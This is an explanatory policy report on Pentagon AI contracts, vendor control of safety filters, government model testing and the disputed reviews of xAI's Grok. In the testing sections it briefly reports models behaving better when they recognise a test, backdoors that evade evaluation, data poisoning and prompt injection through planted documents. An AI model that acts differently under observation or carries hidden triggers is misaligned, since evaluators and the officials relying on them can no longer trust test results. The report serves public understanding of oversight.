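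The news outlet The Information made Google's classified deal public on 28 April. The contract states that the AI "should not be used" for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. It gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

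The original report relied on one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source also confirmed the "all lawful use" terms to Axios, but it may have been the same person. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, posted that Google can't veto usage and had committed to modifying its filters, according to Fortune (2026). Google told Axios that it still supports the "consensus" against both uses "without appropriate human oversight" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*).

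Much less is known about xAI's deal for classified systems, reached in February 2026. Its text is not public, and The Next Web described it as having no apparent restrictions. Fortune reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's. DoD has told Congress little about its May agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use", and in July Warren asked whether all eight companies had the same terms.

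DoD excluded Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of a person's life, and that the law "has not yet caught up". Anthropic's leaders also worried that the military would use models where they are unreliable.

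| Vendor | Limits on use | Control of the filters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions, mostly as existing law and DoD policy define the limits | OpenAI, in its own account | Published in excerpts |
| Google | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight, but no veto | Google, which must help adjust them on request | Reported |
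| xAI | None known | Unknown, though xAI removed some restrictions for GenAI.mil | Reported |
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic trains the model, but the monitor in Claude Gov cannot block anything | Published, mainly through the lawsuit |

### Whose reading of the law counts

DoD accepted OpenAI's terms and punished Anthropic, even though OpenAI's list of forbidden uses includes both of Anthropic's. Laperruque (2026) raised this puzzle in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. Tillipman has the most convincing explanation, which is that Anthropic wanted flat prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's agreement describes similar limits by pointing to existing laws and DoD policies, which DoD interprets.

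The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. Warren told Hegseth that no law prohibits DoD from using lethal autonomous weapons. DoD Directive 3000.09, which covers such weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and DoD decides what is appropriate.

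OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change can't loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence about human control has no date. In June the White House ordered DoD to update the directive within 90 days. If the update relaxed the rules on human judgment, the two sides might disagree about which version applies, and Tillipman points out that outsiders can't settle this without the full contract.

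The cloud-only arrangement gives OpenAI a better argument. A weapon that acts entirely on its own needs a model on board, and OpenAI doesn't supply copies that run on devices in the field, so the arrangement rules out a drone carrying ChatGPT. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a communications link, and preventing that would depend on the contract's wording.

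The surveillance clause depends on the word "intentionally". Laperruque, a specialist in surveillance law, explains that the government generally describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental to some other aim. US Special Operations Command once bought location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to. The government also maintains that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that reading, an officer could ask ChatGPT to trace one American through the purchased records without breaking the clause. The amendment's mention of the "use" of commercial data suggests otherwise, but Laperruque thinks it leaves the question open.

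Other critics doubt that the published excerpts fully represent the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could resolve the uncertainty, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, did not believe that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies. He offered no document to support his suspicion, and he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic.

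### What OpenAI would have to see

OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". A filter on its cloud scans the prompts and answers that pass through it, so it could flag a request to compile a file on a named American. Many cases would be harder to judge because they depend on facts that aren't in the prompt.

An officer might upload a spreadsheet of phone locations and ask which phones were near a certain address overnight. To judge this request, OpenAI would need to know whether the phones belong to Americans, how DoD got the data and what legal authority the officer is relying on. The spreadsheet may contain none of this. A large surveillance project could also arrive as thousands of small requests from different accounts, each harmless on its own, so OpenAI would have to connect them to recognize the project.

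Weapons raise a similar problem. If a model ranks the vehicles in a set of drone images, OpenAI can see the ranking, but any record of whether an officer studied it before approving it would be in another system. One such system is the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir owns and DoD licenses. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the tools on it, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee human operators about five seconds to think before an AI weapon strikes, but OpenAI could not check from its own logs whether they had even that long.

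OpenAI's cleared staff might supply some of the missing context. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that OpenAI's February agreement lets its engineers work inside combatant commands. Their job is to help government employees install and use the system, so they may not be well placed to investigate. The same agreement has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely before releasing it. The Intercept found no such section in the released papers for Google and xAI, but those papers didn't include the two companies' classified-network agreements, which could still contain one.

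OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened. Tillipman adds that termination may not be possible in practice, citing a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it during operations.

A filter can stop a request before anything happens, which makes control of the filters the most valuable term in the agreement. But if OpenAI's filter blocks something that "all lawful purposes" allows, the published text doesn't settle which term takes precedence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He seems to be relying more on OpenAI's bargaining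 power than on a contractual right.

There is good evidence that DoD asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse requests, but no public document shows what it received. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that documents released in a lawsuit include a version of OpenAI's contract describing special "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was DoD's draft and that it rejected the wording, and DoD says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version before withdrawing the confirmation hours later. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text.

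### The case for government control

People who distrust DoD can still object to companies writing the rules of war. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over decisions that are "ultimately state obligations". Voters can remove a government and courts can try a soldier for an unlawful order, but neither voters nor courts have much say over the board of an AI company.

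Company rules can also change quickly. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until about 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work a year later. A company that sets its own limits can tighten them on principle or loosen them for a large contract. If each vendor kept its own list, two officers in the same headquarters might face different rules because one used Gemini and the other used ChatGPT. A vendor also sees only part of an operation, so it may refuse a harmless request.

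These are good reasons for public rules, but not all of them favour leaving the rules to DoD. Hegseth's order came from the executive branch alone. Daniel Castro thinks Congress should settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to private contract terms or executive pressure (summarised in ITIF, 2026). Tillipman also wants answers from Congress and the courts. The government's legal reasoning can stay secret for years. No independent court has ruled on the government's purchases of commercial data, Laperruque notes, and in 2001 Justice Department lawyers defended dragnet surveillance and torture in memos that the government later withdrew.

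The government could also set its own limits when it buys AI. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that states should turn legal and policy aims into technical and contractual requirements that shape a military AI system before anyone uses it. An "any lawful use" clause removes the vendor's limits without putting anything in their place. DoD would need people who understand the models well enough to write good requirements. Toh and Mullins argue that it has lost much of this expertise by paying private companies for decades to develop its technology.

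Some of the vendors' limits also warn of defects, such as a model misidentifying vehicles too often to be used for targeting. DoD can accept such a warning and still make the decision about use itself. If DoD treats every limit as an attempted veto, vendors may become less willing to explain what their models do badly.

### When the settings change after approval

A security specialist quoted by ClearanceJobs said that once DoD can modify the settings, safety becomes "a variable dial rather than a fixed standard". Suppose DoD's testers try Gemini with Google's standard filters in May and approve it for analysts. In July an office asks Google to relax the filter on explosives because it keeps blocking reports about roadside bombs. The request is sensible, but once Google does so, the May tests no longer show how the product in use handles questions about explosives.

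How much testing DoD should repeat depends on what changed. A new threshold on one filter mostly affects one subject, so a short test might be enough. Changing the system prompt or retraining the model to refuse less often can alter its answers on unrelated subjects, so testers would have to start again. Google's contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell who may ask for a change or whether the official who signed the authorization to operate would hear about it.

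Vendors also change safety settings after the contract is signed. OpenAI can update its filters at its own discretion, so after a change like the tighter hacking limits in GPT-6.2, a military cyber unit could find that a tool it had already tested now refuses its requests. The White House memorandum of June 2026 bans unapproved changes, and the ban also covers preventing the use of a system, disabling it or degrading it. A filter that refuses lawful requests arguably prevents use, so OpenAI may keep control over its filters only if DoD approves them in advance.

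The memorandum's ban covers changes by companies and adversaries, but it doesn't mention requests from a DoD office for looser filters, which may be a more likely way for settings to drift from the approved configuration. Civilian buyers have a partial safeguard because the General Services Administration's clause requires vendors to give notice of changes to the model, according to The Legal 500.

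DoD's October 2026 guidance on "unbiased AI" could lead to further changes. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond after DoD notifies it in writing of an answer that appears untruthful or ideologically slanted, and may then have to take corrective action. If the correction means retraining the model, DoD should repeat its security tests as well as check that the model no longer gives the offending answer.

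## Who tests the model before it is approved, and how?

Repeating a test is useful only if the original test was good. The best public description of DoD's testing comes from the lawsuit over Claude, in which Anthropic described the process and the government did not dispute its account.

Cloud providers and DoD test a new Claude model's security and evaluate its behaviour before DoD approves it for operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The testers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation, and its staff only respond to DoD's feedback and requests. Anthropic cannot patch a model that DoD has already installed, so to change it, the company has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

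For the analyst's task, such a test might use a few hundred old intelligence reports. The new model, the old model and some experienced analysts would each summarise them, and graders would count the errors without knowing who or what wrote each summary. The test would include analysts because they make mistakes too, and a model that misstates one report in fifty might still be more accurate than a tired analyst.

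The judge's description of the tests leaves out how many prompts DoD uses, how it scores the answers, which office is in charge and whether any Claude model has failed. DoD has not given a comparable account for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok.

DoD largely ignored these tests in its case against Anthropic. In a March 2026 memorandum, it warned that Claude might "drift" or contain hidden biases and backdoors, but its file contained no discussion of its ability to test each model and no explanation of why testing would miss such problems. A backdoor with a secret trigger can survive ordinary evaluation, so DoD could have argued that testing could miss one. But that argument would apply equally to the other vendors, and DoD conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

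### Testers inside DoD

In January 2025 the CDAO, which later bought the four vendors' models, reported on a pilot that closely resembled the analyst's task. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military medical system looked for faults in three popular language models by using them to summarise clinical notes and answer medical questions. They recorded more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

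The pilot used testers who could recognise a bad clinical summary, which software engineers might not be able to do. But the CDAO announced a count of problems without giving a failure rate or naming the models. A hospital commander could learn from this that the models make mistakes, but not which model makes the fewest or whether any is good enough to use.

The CDAO was testing technology that it also promotes within DoD. In 1983 Congress created a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, saying much of its work was redundant. The office concentrates on major weapons programmes and would not normally review a chatbot subscription, but the cuts left DoD with fewer independent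 testers just before it made its frontier AI awards.

### What CAISI tests

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST. The agreements cover joint research and tests both before and after a model's release. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on national security.

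DoD had already offered Gemini on GenAI.mil for five months when these agreements were made, and it had reached a deal in February to use Grok on classified systems. Companies also don't have to fix the problems that CAISI finds, since the agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements".

In April 2026, for example, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) before it saw the results, and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. One of them, PortBench, is CAISI's unpublished test of how well a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The staff first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure they had set the model up correctly.

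| Benchmark | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (visual puzzles) | Only to a few outside parties | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by one and five points on the two public benchmarks, and by 16 and 17 points on the other two. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests, which is a reason to be careful with any vendor's system card.

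CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. A model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so Opus would solve about three in four of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. GPT-5.5, which scored 1260, would solve more than nine in ten of them.

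These tests don't measure whether a model can summarise a missile report. CAISI covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its scores rank models against each other but don't set a minimum for any job.

### What CAISI no longer publishes

In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. At the end of the month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official, asking them to let the centre publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

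Despite the halt, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 all concern Chinese products. The American models that DoD uses appear in them mainly for comparison, so an agency can learn little from the reports about the safeguards on the product it is buying.

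CAISI is also small and unsettled. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next month the Commerce Department, without explanation, took down web text about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Burns's successor resigned within months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

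Critics fear that officials could use this arrangement to alter or mute unwelcome findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more money and influence. Either could happen. For now, an agency that sees CAISI's unpublished results may learn a lot from them, but outsiders cannot check whether the results support the decision to buy. In autumn 2026 the centre changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

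### Dangerous abilities and useful ones

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how testers measure the damage someone could do with a model. In one test, Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

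A second test gave the models 41 known weaknesses in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, whereas the best models did so for about 20 of the 41. The testers noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded system.

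The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. An agency that wants to know whether a tool suits its analysts has to test the exact product, with its filters and system prompt in place. A high score also means different things to different buyers. Skill at breaking into browsers is a reason for caution in an office chatbot, but a military cyber unit might buy the model for that skill.

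Testers also examine "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know. Scale AI worked with CAISI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged about 50% accuracy, with the best reaching roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Researchers had expected them to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

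In November 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about how to run uplift studies. An agency could apply the same idea to ordinary work by giving one group of analysts the model and another group none, then comparing the speed and accuracy of their summaries. This would show whether the model helps analysts, which benchmarks miss because a fairly accurate model can still make analysts worse if they stop checking its work.

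GSA comes closer to testing everyday usefulness. When it opened USAi in August 2025, officials described checking models for harmful answers, measuring how well they answer questions, and red teaming them. Few of the results are public, and the best known, on Grok, came out through the press. A good result does not guarantee that a model stays on the platform. GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi on 27 February 2026, the day Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products. In its announcement, as the court quoted it, GSA referred to politics and national security but not to any test.

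In July 2026 NIST also announced a broader programme, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data reserved for the tests (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the platform later included tasks such as summarising long documents, its scores would be more relevant to most agencies than those from a hacking benchmark.

Testing can cause harm when the model has tools and weak safeguards, as Anthropic's accidental intrusions during cybersecurity tests showed. In autumn 2026 CAISI, the NSA's AI security centre and the civilian cyber agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices include confirming that a misbehaving AI agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

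### The June 2026 framework

The White House order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" and gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set it up. The agencies may share their assessments with developers.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If so, the developer can give officials up to 30 days' early access and work with them to choose the trusted partners who receive the model next. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days.

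Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Officials worried that users could write prompts to get around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, a Wall Street Journal reporter explained in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

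The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims licensing. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just shut down a competitor's product, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The June and July events support its argument about pressure on companies, but they are weaker evidence of how the finished framework works because the administration didn't complete it until early August.

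There is little evidence about the finished version. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or disclose which companies took part, so an outsider cannot tell whether a model on GenAI.mil went through the review.

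The White House decided not to publish the framework. Officials told a handful of technology companies so at a private briefing, according to anonymous sources in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, and some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew nothing about. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework does not restrict open models after their release.

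The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the AI evaluation framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

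Publishing the exact hacking tasks would let developers train for them, so some secrecy is reasonable. It is harder to justify withholding which models the framework covers and who may see it. Both questions were among those still open in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a test based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

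For an agency buying a model, the main limitation is that the order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities.

### Why passing a test proves only so much

Suppose DoD's testers have a model summarize 300 reports and find no serious errors. If the model's true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. If a million of the tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil asked for summaries, an error rate just under 1% would produce nearly 10,000 summaries with serious errors.

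Even that calculation holds only if the test reports resemble the real ones. Analysts will paste in poor translations, scanned tables and documents far longer than any the testers tried. An adversary who plants text for the model to read will look for inputs the testers did not think of.

Tests are harder to design when the model acts on its own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result. For example, a test that checks only the recipients would pass the analyst's tool if it sent a summary to the correct five people but first saved a copy in a folder open to the whole command. Testers therefore have to read the record of every step, which takes far longer than checking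 the result.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported signs that theirs do. DoD has an advantage over the vendors here because it can test with real documents and ordinary requests instead of invented scenarios. It can also compare test results with a sample of the model's work after approval, since it or its contractor holds the logs on a closed network. If the summaries were much worse in daily use than in the tests, officials would know the tests had misled them, though perhaps only because the real reports were harder.

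Developers can accidentally spoil a test if its questions end up in their training data. The gap between DeepSeek's results on public and private benchmarks is consistent with this, and CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer had seen. Keeping questions secret prevents the problem, but it also stops outside researchers from finding badly written questions or scoring mistakes.

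DoD has not published the score a model must reach before an official may approve it, and a single score would not work for every use. Matching a human analyst is a natural standard, and DoD's comparison with human answers suggests that it may use something similar. That standard would be incomplete, because different analysts tend to misread different reports, while a model that misreads a certain kind of table will probably do so for everyone who uses it.

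An agency could also set its pass mark before it sees a model's results, as CAISI did with its list of benchmarks for DeepSeek. Otherwise, an office working to Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models could decide that whatever score the model achieved was good enough.

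## What happened when agencies reviewed Grok?

At least three government offices examined Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and raised concerns before DoD agreed in February 2026 to use it for classified work. Most public information about the reviews comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), published on 27 February. The article relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. The agencies have not released the documents, but GSA and DoD gave the newspaper on-the-record statements, and neither disputed the findings.

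### Two early reviews and an award

Under President Biden, DoD's AI office, the CDAO, declined to pursue any use of Grok. According to the Journal's anonymous sources, the office found the data behind the model hard to trace, thought its guardrails were weak, and concluded that Grok did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. The sources also said xAI had done too little red teaming of Grok.

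The complaint about training data matters because of the risk of poisoning. According to MeriTalk, Warren later wrote to DoD that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, Musk's social network, where Musk had asked users to help with the training. Anyone who can post on X, including a foreign intelligence service, could try to poison that data.

In November 2024 the NSA conducted a classified review of several language models. People familiar with it told the Journal that Grok had particular security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not, and that the result deterred some parts of DoD from using it. Nobody has said publicly what the concerns were, or whether they involved the model's answers, the company or the way xAI ran its service. The NSA can't have reviewed Grok 4, which GSA tested later, because xAI didn't release it until July 2025.

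That same month, the CDAO gave xAI one of its four frontier AI awards. DoD announced the award and its $200 million ceiling. *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, puts the initial contract at $2 million. How DoD chose xAI is less clear. NBC News reported, citing a former defence employee, that xAI was a late addition to the list.

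The award paid for development work and didn't put Grok on a classified network, so it did not by itself contradict the NSA. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than DoD had spent on the four contracts. Her criticism applied equally to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### GSA's two verdicts

GSA had also begun evaluating Grok in 2025. In August FedScoop found an xAI service agreement on a reseller's website with a file marked as approved by GSA on 26 June. But Grok was not on USAi, the platform where agencies try out models. GSA said only that its evaluations were continuing and followed "rigorous safety protocols".

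In September GSA announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. The agreement offered an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP authorization (GSA, 2025), which implies that the basic product didn't have it yet. FedScoop reported that a GSA official said at the time that the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met GSA guidelines, but GSA still didn't add it to USAi.

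Four months later, GSA's own testers reached the opposite conclusion. Their 33-page report, with a summary dated 15 January 2026, found that Grok-4 did not meet GSA's safety expectations, according to the Journal. The failures were not limited to unusual cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". That means Grok, without extra filters or instructions, tended to comply with requests it should have refused.

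Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes federal use of Grok, adds in its statement *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* that GSA officials thought the model was open to manipulation. A model that complies too readily may also be an easier target for prompt injection, which matters even for an analyst who never asks for anything dangerous.

GSA has not explained how Grok 4 could pass in September and fail in January. The testers may have used different configurations, since a model could pass with xAI's filters on and fail without them. They may have applied a lower standard to a product that agencies could choose to buy than to one that GSA would host itself. Or the official may have overstated the earlier result. If the configurations differed, the January test is probably more relevant to classified work, because a vendor's usual filters may be absent on a closed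 network.

Officials had meanwhile told GSA staff to put xAI's logo on USAi, even though Grok was unavailable there, largely because of the safety concerns. The Journal's reporters saw the logo themselves, but they relied on unnamed people for the instruction and the reason for Grok's absence. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, replied that GSA evaluates frontier models rigorously, had followed its procedures and would "maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". He didn't make clear whether "it" meant the review or Grok's release.

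The Department of Energy also went ahead with Grok. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that the department's own inventory of AI projects listed a Grok pilot at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, with testing and an impact assessment still "in-progress". Branch works for Public Citizen, an advocacy group, but officials could easily have corrected a false claim about a government inventory.

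### The memos and the February agreement

DoD announced its plans for Grok before the date on the GSA testers' summary. On 12 January Hegseth visited SpaceX's headquarters and promised to put leading AI models "on every unclassified and classified network" and to add Grok by the end of the month, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy*. The controversy was over sexualised images of real people, including minors, that Grok had generated for X users. Several governments had opened investigations or blocked the service.

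Matthew Johnson, DoD's chief of responsible AI at the time, led a team that had already circulated memos about Grok's safety problems. The memos questioned whether the model was in line with government ethics and standards. The Journal reported that they went up the chain of command, but what senior officials did with them is not public.

Johnson left in mid-February, but the reason is not on the record. People familiar with the matter said he resigned partly because safety and governance had become an afterthought in DoD's push to expand AI. When the Journal asked him, he pointed to a LinkedIn post that praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations" without naming Grok. Warren's office later wrote, without citing a source, that his warnings had received "little to no attention."

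On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use, and a defence official confirmed it. Claude had until then been the only model on DoD's classified systems, and DoD was threatening to drop Anthropic over its limits on how Claude could be used. DoD therefore had an urgent reason to want another supplier, whatever its reviewers thought of Grok.

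At the time, six senators were waiting for answers to a letter asking what restrictions DoD placed on AI and how it would reduce the risks of using Grok (Office of Senator Ossoff, *Grok letter to DoD Hegseth*, 2026). They had set a deadline of 2 March, a week after the agreement became public.

The Journal reported that some officials found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games. The same trait that worried GSA's testers, its readiness to go along with requests, may explain this. But Gregory Allen, an analyst who used to work on DoD's AI strategy, told the newspaper that Grok did not match Claude across the abilities that matter to the department.

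People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said that recent tests showed it was more prone to data poisoning than other models. They gave no details, and the claim is hard to interpret because researchers usually study poisoning by training their own models on corrupted text, which an agency can't do with Grok. The testers may instead have planted false material where Grok would find it when searching. That weakness would matter much less on a closed network where the model can't search X or the web, although an analyst could still paste in a planted document.

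Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. DoD spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies" on board. His quoted remarks did not address the NSA's review or the memos.

### Warren's ten questions

On 15 March, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that it was "unclear what assurances or documentation xAI has provided" about Grok's security safeguards, data handling and safety controls. She also said it was unclear whether DoD had evaluated those assurances before allowing Grok onto classified systems.

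Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. She set a deadline of 30 March for ten requests:

1. A copy of the agreement on classified use.
2. DoD's communications about it with Musk, his employees or anyone acting for him.
3. DoD's communications about it with xAI's staff.
4. The safeguards that stop Grok from leaking sensitive or classified information.
5. The safeguards against cyberattacks on Grok, including data poisoning.
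6. Whether DoD had required fixes for the concerns that GSA and the NSA raised, with a summary of each concern and the agencies' communications with DoD.
7. Whether DoD had required fixes for the former responsible-AI chief's concerns.
8. How DoD would integrate Grok into classified systems.
9. Whether Grok would enter critical operational systems and, if so, what would prevent targeting errors.
10. Whether DoD had done any test and evaluation of Grok, and what that consisted of.

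The fourth request followed a 2025 incident, noted by Warren citing the BBC, in which hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations appeared in Google's search results. The fault was in the consumer service and couldn't happen with a copy of Grok on a closed network, but it suggests that xAI had been careless with its users' data.

Warren described test and evaluation as "typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". That is too strong, because the Pentagon's independent test office wouldn't normally examine a chatbot. Still, DoD could have answered the basic question yes or no without revealing anything secret.

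DoD has published no reply. It had also faced questions about xAI the year before. After the July award, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked several questions, including whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government and who would be responsible for failures that Grok caused (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). On 6 July 2026, she complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* of DoD's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers (Warren, 2026).

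The same July letter is also the best evidence that she never received the agreement. In it, she asked how xAI's February terms differed from those DoD had signed with eight companies in May, which she would not have needed to ask if she'd had the text. She also cited Axios as her source for the February deal. DoD may have told Congress something in a classified setting, though probably not much, given how she described its answers.

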